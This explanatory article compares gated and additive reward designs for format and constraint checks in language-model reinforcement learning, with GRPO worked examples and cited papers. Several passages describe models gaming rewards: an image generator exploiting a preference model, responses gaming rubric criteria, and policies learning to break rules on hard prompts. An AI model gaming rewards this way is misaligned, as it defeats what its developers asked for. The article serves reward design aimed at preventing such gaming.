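# Multiplicative Gates and Additive Penalties for Format and Constraint Violations in Language Model Rewards

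## How reinforcement learning uses a reward with several parts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply it to models that have already learned from large amounts of text. It suits mathematics, programming and the use of software tools particularly well because a program can check the results. Designers often want an answer to do the task well and also obey a rule about its form or content, such as a required layout, a language or a list of forbidden words. Because the procedure takes only one number per answer, the designer has to combine the separate scores for an answer into a single number, called a composite reward. Two simple ways to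 do this are to multiply the scores and to subtract a penalty.

### A right answer without its tags

Suppose a model is prompted to find the area of a rectangle measuring 7 by 8 centimetres and to put its final answer between answer tags, which mark where the answer begins and ends so that a program can find it. The model multiplies correctly and finishes with the sentence "The area is 56 square centimetres", but leaves out the tags. Whoever designs the reward must decide how much reward to give a correct answer that breaks the format rule.

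The task score, q, measures how well the output does the task, ignoring format. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is 1. The validity indicator, v, is 1 if the output passes the format or constraint check and 0 if it fails; here it is 0. The penalty for a violation, λ, is a positive number that the designer chooses.

A multiplicative gate sets

reward = v × q

so an invalid output earns zero whatever its quality. An additive penalty sets

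reward = q − λ(1 − v)

so an invalid output keeps its task score less a fixed amount. With λ at 0.5, the four possible kinds of answer to the rectangle question earn the following.

| Output | q | v | Gate | Penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, without tags | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, with tags | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

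The two designs give different rewards only when an answer lacks its tags, and they do so for every such answer. The gate gives the untagged 56 no more reward than a wrong answer. The penalty gives it half the reward of a perfect answer, which is more than a tagged wrong answer receives.

### Why designers check the format

Part of the reason is that a program has to find an answer before it can grade it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a reasoning model on maths problems. The model had to give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that simple rules could compare it with the known solution.

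This dependence can change the rewards in the table above. If the grader reads only the text between the answer tags, the correct but untagged 56 gets a task score of 0, and the additive penalty lowers the total reward to −0.5 instead of 0.5. For the penalty to work as written, the designer needs a second, looser way to extract the answer, or has to apply the format check to something the grader doesn't need.

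The need for structure is even clearer in tool use, because another program executes the model's tool call, such as a request to a weather service, and a malformed call may not run. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on tool calling with a format reward of 1 or 0. An output earned 1 only if it followed the required structure, with separate tags for the reasoning, tool calls and final response, and contained every necessary field in the right order. A separate correctness reward compared the tool's name, parameter names and parameter contents with those in a reference call.

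The answer tags in the rectangle example help the grader, but other rules exist because people want them. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For its successor, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this slightly lowered the model's performance, but the developers accepted the loss because readers preferred the result. Since this reward varies by degree, a designer who wanted to turn it into a validity indicator would have to choose a cut-off, such as 95 per cent of words in the target language, and treat everything below it as a failure.

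### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, and a rollout is one output sampled from it during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, notes that an agent in classical reinforcement learning may collect a reward at every step of a long episode, whereas a language model's whole response usually counts as a single action and earns a single reward.

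One round of training goes as follows:

1. The trainer takes a batch of prompts and samples several rollouts for each.
2. The checker and the grader score every rollout, and the composite formula turns v and q into one reward.
3. The algorithm compares the rewards of rollouts that answer the same prompt.
4. The optimizer changes the model's parameters so that the better rollouts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
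5. The next round samples from the changed policy.

R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps that makes about 5.3 million scored outputs.

The comparison in the third step is the work of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as its yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

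Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how far a single batch can push: once an output's probability has moved past a set ratio in the favoured direction, the update stops pushing it further.

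Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the mechanism with a model that attempts one maths problem eight times. If three attempts are right and earn 1, and five are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this zero-variance group. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, and the effects of omitting it depend on the reward design.

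Adding the same constant to every reward in a group doesn't change any advantage, because the mean changes by the same amount. In this outcome-based form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update therefore pushes the probabilities of the correct multiplication in the rectangle answer and the closing sentence without its tags in the same direction, because the single reward doesn't identify which part of the text earned it.

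### Why the reward may jump from 0 to 1

Most machine learning depends on smooth quantities because the optimizer calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the score. A pass/fail check provides no useful gradient, since its value is constant almost everywhere and jumps between pass and fail. Reinforcement learning can still use such a check as a reward because it never differentiates the reward.

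The argument takes three lines. Write π(o) for the probability that the policy assigns to output o, and r(o) for that output's reward. The expected reward is the sum over all outputs

J = Σ π(o) r(o)

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities π(o). It leaves r(o) alone, since the checker gives a particular string of text the same mark whoever wrote it. The gradient of J, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, is therefore

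∇J = Σ r(o) ∇π(o) = Σ π(o) r(o) ∇log π(o)

The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. The reward appears only as a weight on each sampled output. GRPO replaces that weight with the advantage.

A one-parameter example shows why the jump does no harm. Suppose a policy includes the tags with probability p, and the reward is 1 with tags and 0 without. The expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so it rises smoothly with p even though each output's reward is either 0 or 1.

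Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) state in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* the general condition that the model's probabilities must be differentiable in its parameters, while the scored quantity "need not be differentiable, or even continuous". Designers widely use rewards that are not differentiable. For example, *Learning to Present* (2026) trains a model to produce slide presentations with a reward that combines yes/no rules, the parsing of web-page code and scores from another language model, and no gradient passes through any of them.

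This freedom makes the estimate noisier. Asadulaev and colleagues note that an estimator of this kind uses only the value of the score and ignores its slope. An output that lacks one closing tag and an output that ignored the instruction entirely both have v = 0, so the check does not show that the first was nearly valid. The policy can learn the rule only if its own samples include some outputs that pass and some that fail, and the composite reward scores them differently.

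### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training runs include a second kind of penalty, which has nothing to do with λ. It discourages the policy as a whole from moving too far from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: sample outputs from the policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference, and average. The objective becomes

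expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength. With β at zero, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the objective makes no reference to the starting model at all, and training may erase abilities that the reward does not measure.

If the starting model writes the required tags 1 per cent of the time, a policy that always writes them has a KL divergence from it of at least ln 100, about 4.6. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, which in the formula above gives a KL penalty of 0.18 for a divergence of 4.6. With the β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty is below 0.005. That is negligible next to a reward that can change by a whole point, so with settings like these the composite reward determines nearly all of what the policy learns.

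Lambert's textbook reports that many recipes for reasoning models now switch off the KL term. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it to stabilize long runs and limit overfitting to spurious reward signals, but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy to keep the term from dominating. R1-Zero's training replaced its reference every 400 steps. GRPO puts the KL term in the training objective, outside the reward, so the term is not used to compute the advantage. Below, "reward" means only the composite of v and q.

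### The sum in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reward for reasoning tasks was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward encouraged the model to enclose its reasoning in thinking tags. A grader that checks a boxed answer doesn't need those tags, so a response could in principle earn one reward without the other.

This sum is equivalent to an additive penalty. If each part is worth 1 or 0, the total is q + v, which equals q − (1 − v) + 1. That is the penalty formula with λ = 1 and an added constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. A right answer without the thinking tags received the same reward as a wrong answer with them. Training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports no comparison run with a gated reward, so the gain is weak evidence about the sum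 itself.

Other developers adopted the pattern within weeks. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to replicate the model and lists accuracy and format rewards together for many of them, including Logic-RL, TinyZero and Mini-R1. But Oat-Zero and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero used only an accuracy reward, and DAPO combined accuracy with a length term. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues described adding up all the components and applying GRPO to the total as the general approach to training with several rewards.

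Research on response length introduced multiplication as an alternative to addition, using a second score that varies by degree. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two families of reward, R + λS and R × S, where R is the task reward and S is a length-dependent score. They class most earlier methods of length control as additive, including some that apply the length term only to correct answers, and propose a multiplicative method. If S is replaced with a pass/fail indicator, their product becomes the gate. Many published reward formulas are hybrids of the additive and multiplicative forms.

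## Writing the validity check into the score

When correctness and validity are both binary, a reward has only four values to set. Listing them shows which outputs a design encourages, which can be hard to see from the formula alone. The published rewards below follow five patterns: a pure gate, an additive penalty, an additive bonus, a gate with a floor, and a fixed negative score for every invalid output.

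### Five patterns and their payoffs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a pure gate to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. After each proof the model must analyse its own work and give the proof a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The reward is

R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_format is the validity indicator, equal to 1 only if both the proof and the analysis follow the prescribed format. R_Y is a verifier model's score for the proof. R_Z rates the analysis and is the product of two numbers. The first measures how close the model's own score for the proof came to the verifier's, and the second measures whether the faults listed in the analysis were real and justified the model's score.

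A rigorous proof with an accurate analysis earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model reports the flaw accurately, and 0 if the model awards itself full marks. Shao and colleagues wanted the model to earn a higher reward for admitting an error than for falsely claiming success. A format failure reduces all of these rewards to 0.

In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an additive penalty. They subtracted γ = 0.5 (the λ of the penalty formula) from a correctness reward of 1 or 0 whenever the format was wrong. Their model was supposed to write one block of reasoning and then one summary, but it occasionally closed the reasoning block several times and repeated the same right answer each time. They argued that such a response should count as neither fully correct nor incorrect. Changing γ made little difference because violations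 were so rare, so their results don't test the penalty. *FrameMind* (2025), which trains a model to reason about video, sets the penalty at 1. A right answer in the wrong format then earns 0, the same as a wrong answer in the right format, not counting the reward's separate terms for tool use and number of turns.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, used an additive bonus to train a maths model. A right answer earned 1.0, and good formatting added 0.1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

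The gate with a floor comes from *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), which tested whether a small model could learn to reason about other people's beliefs. An output earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right tags. The grader checked the answer only if the tags were right, and a correct answer earned a further 1. The reward is therefore v(0.1 + q).

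In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a finance model with a reward that gave any output in the wrong format a fixed score of −2, without checking its answer. Outputs in the right format received 2 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one.

| Pattern | Source | Valid, right | Valid, wrong | Invalid, right | Invalid, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gate | Shao and colleagues | 1 | 0 to 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
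| Additive penalty | Mao and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Additive bonus | Ding and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gate with a floor | Sarangi and Salam | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed negative score | Pang and colleagues | 2 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |

The additive bonus and the gate with a floor give the same reward in three of the four outcomes. They differ on a right answer in the wrong format, which earns 1.0 with the additive bonus and nothing with the gate. Both papers present the reward as a correctness part plus a format part, so the plus sign alone doesn't show this difference, which comes from when the grader runs.

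### Different formulas for the same reward

A bonus for obeying the rule and an equal penalty for breaking it differ only by a constant. For a bonus of size b,

q + bv = q − b(1 − v) + b

GRPO removes the constant b when it subtracts the group mean. Even without that step, b would not change the expected gradient, because it would add b × Σ∇π(o), which is zero since the probabilities of all outputs total 1. Ding and colleagues could therefore have assigned rewards of 1, 0, 0.9 and −0.1 to the four outcomes and trained the same model. *SpaceTools* (2025), on spatial reasoning with tools, describes a format bonus with a weight from 0 to 1, which the developers explored but left out of the final training. These weights cover the same designs as penalties from 0 to 1, and a weight of 1 gives the equal-weight sum in *DeepSeek-R1*.

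If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no effect either. We can then shift and scale any of these rewards so that the best outcome gets 1 and a wrong answer in the wrong format gets 0, which makes them directly comparable.

| Source | Valid, right | Valid, wrong | Invalid, right | Invalid, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 1 | 0 to 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
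| Sarangi and Salam | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| *FrameMind* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mao and colleagues | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |

On this scale, the reward in *FEVO* is a gate with a small floor, very close to that of Sarangi and Salam, even though the −2 looks severe. Pang and colleagues trained with a relative of PPO instead of GRPO, so their larger reward values may have affected the size of each update, though not the relative gaps between outcomes.

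In the three additive rewards, the two middle columns add up to 1. Following the format rule adds the same amount to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Under a gate, validity adds the whole reward when the answer is right and little or nothing when it is wrong.

### When the grader cannot read an invalid output

An additive reward behaves this way only if the grader can find the answer in a malformed output. If it can't, q is 0 whenever v is 0, which means that q equals vq. Substituting this into the additive penalty gives

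q − λ(1 − v) = vq − λ(1 − v) = v(q + λ) − λ

The last expression is a gate plus a reward of λ for validity, minus a constant that has no effect. If a designer sets a penalty of 0.5 but the grader scores only tagged answers, the result is a gate with a floor of 0.5 for valid answers. Without the constant, the reward is 1.5 for a valid right answer, 0.5 for a valid wrong answer and 0 for anything invalid.

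In this situation, raising the penalty λ to eliminate format errors also narrows the relative gap between wrong answers and right ones. A valid wrong answer earns λ/(1 + λ) of the maximum, which is a third when λ is 0.5, half when it is 1, and three quarters when it is 3.

If the format term is left out instead, the reward is q alone, which is already a pure gate because q equals vq. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind. Its model reasons in rounds and ends each one with a summary, and the next round sees only the original question and the latest summary. If the model breaks the format, the attempt stops before it reaches an answer that could earn the task reward. An added format reward would have rewarded wrong answers for having the right layout. The model had already learned the format from examples before reinforcement learning began, which made it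 safer to leave the format unrewarded.

This works only if the check and the grader agree. If there is no format term, a grader that finds a number anywhere in the text will give an untagged answer full reward. A designer can run four hand-written outputs, one for each outcome, through the complete scoring program to see which reward is in force.

### Gates on validity and gates on correctness

*InftyThink+* also multiplies two scores, but for a different purpose. Its task reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and its efficiency reward is

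1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

where n is the number of rounds used and φ the maximum allowed. If the limit were five rounds, a correct answer would earn 1 in one round, 0.84 in three and 0.36 in five. A wrong answer earns 0 however quickly it arrives, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

This is a correctness gate, which checks that the answer is right and multiplies the result by a score for some other quality. A validity gate checks that the output obeys the rule, and the score it multiplies measures how well the output did the task. Writers call both gated rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a correctness check multiplied by the output of a discriminator, a second model that estimates how likely the text is to be human-written.

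If both scores are either 0 or 1 and the reward is their product, the two gates are identical, because only a valid, correct answer gets a nonzero reward. They differ once the design adds a small bonus. The table below compares three ways of attaching 0.1 points to format.

| Reward | Valid, right | Valid, wrong | Invalid, right | Invalid, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity gate with a floor, v(0.1 + q) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
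| Correctness gate, q(1 + 0.1v) | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Additive bonus, q + 0.1v | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The correctness gate gives no reward for a wrong answer, even a well-formatted one. But it hardly enforces the format, since a right answer that ignores it loses only 0.1. The validity gate enforces the format strictly and gives a small reward for a wrong answer. Evidence that a correctness gate prevents a certain kind of gaming is therefore not direct evidence about a validity gate.

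Some rewards contain both a correctness gate and an additive format term. *Thyme* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images, uses

result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

The consistency score measures whether the final answer follows from the reasoning before it. In a plain sum, a model could earn consistency points by reasoning coherently to a wrong answer, so *Thyme* counts them only when the answer is right. It adds the format score whether or not the answer is right. If each part is 0 or 1, a right, consistent and well-formatted answer earns 2, and the same answer in the wrong format earns 1.5. A wrong answer earns 0.5 for good format, whether or not its reasoning is consistent.

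### When task scores can be negative

A gate penalizes a violation only if the task score is positive. Suppose a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives task scores from −3 to 3. If a poor answer scores −2 and also breaks the format rule, the gate multiplies −2 by 0, so breaking the rule raises the reward by two points.

The effect is worst on hard prompts, where most answers score badly. For example, four answers might have task scores of −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −2, with only the last breaking the rule. After the gate, their rewards are −2.5, −2, −1.5 and 0, and the mean is −1.5. The invalid answer then has an advantage of about 1.6 and the best valid answer has an advantage of zero, so GRPO makes the violation more likely.

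Damani and colleagues state a condition that rules this out on average. They show that the expected value of their gated reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average of the other term. If that average can be negative, raising the pass rate can lower the expected reward, in which case training discourages passing. They call the condition "positive affinity" and meet it by using the discriminator's probability directly, which lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm of that probability would break the condition because it is negative. Their gate is on correctness, but the algebra is the same for a gate on validity.

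The safe requirement is that no valid output can score below zero. A positive average is not enough. If half the valid answers score 3 and half score −2, the average is 0.5, but each of the poor answers would still score higher if it were invalid. A policy that can tell when its answer is likely to be poor could learn to obey the rule on easy prompts and break it on hard ones.

One fix is to shift the scale before multiplying. If 3 is added to every task score, the range becomes 0 to 6, and the poor answer earns 1 if valid and 0 if invalid. The shift requires a known minimum, so a reward model whose raw scores have no lower limit needs a function that first maps them into a fixed range.

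A second repair is to give every invalid output a fixed score below the lowest valid one, as *FEVO* does by setting −2 below −1.5. Had Pang and colleagues multiplied their scores by a pass/fail indicator instead, an invalid output would have earned 0, which beats a valid wrong answer by 1.5 points. The fixed score and the shifted gate are the same repair. Scoring invalid outputs at −m gives

vq − m(1 − v) = v(q + m) − m

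which is a gate on scores shifted up by m, less a constant.

However, the size of the shift matters. Under an additive penalty, adding a constant m to every task score q has no effect on the update. Under a gate, the same constant becomes an extra reward for validity, since v(q + m) equals vq + mv. Damani and colleagues list as an advantage of gating that the reward needs no coefficient to weigh one term against the other. That is true only once the scale of the task score is fixed, because the choice of zero point acts as a weight.

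The third repair cancels only positive scores. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained image generators with a preference model based on about 5 million human votes. They audited the trained model and found that it repeatedly gamed the preference model in two ways, by adding garbled text nobody had requested and by drifting towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. They built detectors for both and applied each only to prompts where the behaviour would be a fault.

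The paper's preference score z has the batch average subtracted, so an average image scores 0 and below-average images have negative scores. The adjusted score is z for a valid image (v = 1) and the smaller of z and 0 for an invalid one (v = 0). The paper's own formula reverses v, using 1 for a violation. The table shows each repair for a good answer scoring 2 and a poor one scoring −2.

| Treatment of violations | Good, valid | Poor, valid | Good, invalid | Poor, invalid |
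|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by v | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 3, then multiply by v | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score invalid outputs at −3.5 | 2 | −2 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Cancel only positive scores | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Ban and colleagues chose the one-sided version so that passing a detector would earn nothing by itself. A reward for passing would give the policy a new target to exploit. The one-sided version enforces the rule less strictly, because a poor image loses nothing by breaking it, and an offending image that would have scored 2 still ranks above a clean one at −2. The veto also does not affect the separate scores for faithfulness to the prompt and for unwanted additions, so an offending image can still earn reward from those. This suits a detector that guards against gaming of one score. A designer who needs every output to parse would want one of the stricter repairs.

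### Several checks at once

The simplest way to enforce several rules is to multiply their indicators, so that the product is 1 only if the output passes every check. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use such a product on open-ended instructions. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria that a language model checks, and the basic reward is the share of criteria that the response satisfies. During training, a judge model compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer. If the response appears to have gamed a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one marked "Resist". The total is

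share of criteria satisfied × product of the Resist checks

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, one of them a Resist check, and a response fails only that one. A plain average would give it 0.9, so a model could treat the violation as a small deduction, whereas the product gives it 0.

The same strictness makes a product of many checks hard to satisfy. If a policy passes each of ten independent checks 90 per cent of the time, it passes all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Checker errors also accumulate, so ten checks that each wrongly reject 2 per cent of good outputs will together reject about 18 per cent of them. *CARE* can add checks during training, so a faulty new check could eliminate rewards that the policy had been earning legitimately.

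Factors in a product can also take values between 0 and 1. Shao and colleagues train their proof verifier with a reward that multiplies a format check, an accuracy score and a rating of the verifier's analysis. They added the rating because a verifier could otherwise earn full reward while inventing faults.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, wanted a product that no single fault could reduce to zero. They score the reasoning behind correct answers, and a language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. For each undesirable label k, r_k is the share of steps that carry it, and the reward includes the factor

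1 − λ_k r_k

with every λ_k below 1. Even if all the steps carried one bad label, that factor would stay above zero. *SCOPE-RL* gives a reason against each alternative: in a sum, a gain on length can cancel a loss of quality, and in a pure product one category can erase everything else. The complete reward also multiplies by the share of useful steps, so it can still reach zero if no step is useful.

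For a pass/fail check, the corresponding factor is 1 − λ(1 − v). Setting λ to 1 gives the pure gate, while smaller values remove a proportion of the task score instead of a fixed amount. The table shows the reward for a correct answer that breaks up to three rules, with λ at 0.5 for both the penalty and the bounded factors.

| Rules broken | Product of checks | Additive penalties | Bounded factors |
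|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

Under the pure product, once an output breaks one rule, obeying the others does not raise its reward. Additive penalties subtract the same amount for every violation, so a right answer with enough violations scores below a wrong answer that obeys every rule. Bounded factors always keep a right answer above a wrong one, but each further violation lowers the reward by less than the one before. They also have no effect on a wrong answer, because its task score is already zero.

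When checks build on one another, a reward can give partial credit for those passed before the first failure. In an earlier stage of training, *SCOPE-RL* breaks hard problems into sub-questions and rewards each one only if the model answers it and all the previous ones correctly. Half the reward comes from the sub-questions and half from the main problem, which counts only if every sub-question is right. With four sub-questions, a model that gets only the third wrong scores 0.25, even if its final answer is correct. These checks test correctness, but the same rule would fit a tool call, where a program must parse the text before it can look up the tool's name, and must have the name before it can check the parameters.

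## What one training update does under each design

A training update depends on both the reward formula and what the policy currently produces, so the same formula affects a model that nearly always obeys the rule differently from one that rarely does. The expected gradient gives the average direction of the update, and GRPO's group calculations then change how strongly each rollout counts.

### The expected gradient

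Let p be the probability that an output is valid, m₁ the mean task score of valid outputs and m₀ the mean task score of invalid ones. Under a gate only valid outputs earn anything, so the expected reward is J = p m₁. Both factors change with the model's parameters, and the product rule gives

∇J = m₁∇p + p∇m₁

Under an additive penalty the expected reward is J = p m₁ + (1 − p)(m₀ − λ), and its gradient is

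∇J = (m₁ − m₀ + λ)∇p + p∇m₁ + (1 − p)∇m₀

∇p is the direction that makes valid outputs more common, while ∇m₁ and ∇m₀ are the directions that improve the task scores of valid and invalid outputs, respectively. The coefficient of ∇p measures how strongly the update pushes towards valid outputs. The table gives this coefficient for five kinds of prompt, with λ = 0.2.

| Prompt | m₁ | m₀ | Push under the gate | Push under the penalty |
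|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Format makes the task harder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Grader cannot read invalid outputs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A gate pushes the model towards valid outputs more strongly as the model's accuracy rises, and not at all on prompts the model cannot solve. An additive penalty pushes equally hard on easy and hard prompts, as long as following the format doesn't affect accuracy. If following the format lowers accuracy by more than the penalty λ, the penalty trains the model to break the format. A gate never does this if task scores are zero or above.

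The other terms concern quality. Both gradients contain p∇m₁, but only the penalty's contains (1 − p)∇m₀. A gate makes invalid outputs less likely, but their task scores don't affect the update. If only 5 per cent of outputs are valid under a gate, the model learns nothing about how to do the task from the other 95 per cent.

That loss matters because much of what improves an untagged answer should also improve a tagged one: multiplying 7 by 8 doesn't depend on the tags. Suppose the model has the same accuracy, a, with and without them. The gradients then simplify to

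gate: a∇p + p∇a

penalty: λ∇p + ∇a

Under the penalty, the model can learn arithmetic at full speed before it has learned the format. Under the gate, low accuracy slows learning of the format, and frequent format errors slow learning of the task. A multiplier that removes only a share λ of the task score falls between the two, with a gradient of λa∇p + (1 − λ + λp)∇a. In their work on response length, Li and colleagues point out that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, such a multiplier is the same as a penalty that applies only to right answers.

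A product of many checks weakens the gradient further. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses chains of H steps that must all succeed, each with probability p. The whole chain succeeds with probability p^H, which has the gradient H p^(H−1)∇p. A sum that gives one point per successful step has the gradient H∇p. The extra factor in the product's gradient, p^(H−1), is about 0.006 for 100 steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, and about 0.39 for ten checks that each pass 90 per cent of the time. The paper proposes starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as p rises.

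Gradients can also shrink for reasons unrelated to multiplication. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) assigns a reward of 1 to successes, a smaller reward c to fallbacks, and 0 to errors. It proves that as the policy settles on one of these outcomes, the size of the gradient falls at least in proportion to the probability of the other two. A gate with a floor has the same three reward levels, with a valid wrong answer as the fallback. A model that almost always writes valid wrong answers therefore gets almost no expected gradient towards right ones, however much higher their reward is.

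*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, applies similar reasoning to a correctness gate. Its original reward added points for desirable behaviour to a correctness score, so the gradient pushed the model towards that behaviour even when the answer was wrong, and the model fell into degenerate behaviour at step 1,302. Multiplying the behaviour points by correctness nearly removes this push when the answer is wrong.

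The account also argues that a hard 0/1 gate destabilizes training because it is discontinuous, and recommends the smooth gate f × sigmoid(f), where f is a graded correctness score. That argument doesn't hold for policy gradients, which never differentiate the reward. The smooth gate does help by giving partial credit, since its value is 0.31 for an answer with f = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. But multiplying by f alone would also give partial credit, because it comes from the graded score.

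### A group of eight

The expected gradient averages over every output the policy might write, but GRPO compares only a small sample. Suppose a group contains eight rollouts, two for each combination of right or wrong and valid or invalid, and λ is again 0.2. The mean reward is 0.4 under the penalty and 0.25 under the gate, with standard deviations of about 0.51 and 0.43 respectively.

| Two rollouts of each kind | Reward, penalty | Advantage, penalty | Reward, gate | Advantage, gate |
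|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, right | 1 | +1.18 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Valid, wrong | 0 | −0.78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Invalid, right | 0.8 | +0.78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Invalid, wrong | −0.2 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.58 |

A correct but invalid answer, such as the untagged 56, becomes more likely under the penalty and less likely under the gate. An update with the penalty can therefore reinforce outputs that break the rule, even though the penalty lowers their reward.

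Under the penalty, right answers have a mean advantage of +0.98 and wrong ones −0.98, while valid answers average +0.20 and invalid ones −0.20. The gap for correctness is five times the gap for validity, as expected when λ is one fifth. Under the gate, both gaps are 1.15, so the update from this group reinforces correctness and validity equally.

Both designs also make the valid wrong answers less likely, including their tags, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The tags still become more likely overall because the valid right answers raise their probability by more than the valid wrong answers lower it.

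With the additive penalty, an invalid right answer has a reward of 1 − λ, so its advantage is positive only if the group's mean is lower than that. In the group above, this holds for any λ below 1. Now suppose the model has improved, and the group contains six valid right answers, one valid wrong answer and one invalid right answer. The mean is 0.85, the invalid right answer's reward is still 0.8, and its advantage is about −0.15. The update therefore discourages untagged right answers, although it reinforced them early in training under the same penalty.

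### Groups in which only validity varies

On an easy prompt, all eight rollouts may have the right answer and only one may be invalid. Under the gate, the invalid rollout gets a reward of 0 and the other seven get 1, which gives advantages of −2.65 and +0.38. Under the penalty, the invalid rollout gets 1 − λ. Reducing λ brings that reward closer to the mean but shrinks the standard deviation by the same proportion, so the advantages are the same as under the gate for any positive λ, whether it is 0.01 or 1.

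Without division by the standard deviation, λ changes the size of the advantage. The response that breaks the rule has an advantage of −0.875 under the gate and −0.875λ under the penalty, or about −0.18 when λ is 0.2. Implementations that do divide often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the penalty would still have little effect if λ were extremely small.

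On a hard prompt, all eight answers may be wrong and four of them invalid. Under the gate, every answer earns 0, so the group has zero variance. Under the penalty, the four valid answers earn 0 and the four invalid ones earn −λ, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the value of λ. The model can learn only validity from this group, and the advantage gap between valid and invalid answers is 2, compared with 0.39 in the mixed group. A gate with a floor gives the same advantages, because valid wrong answers earn a small reward and invalid ones earn 0.

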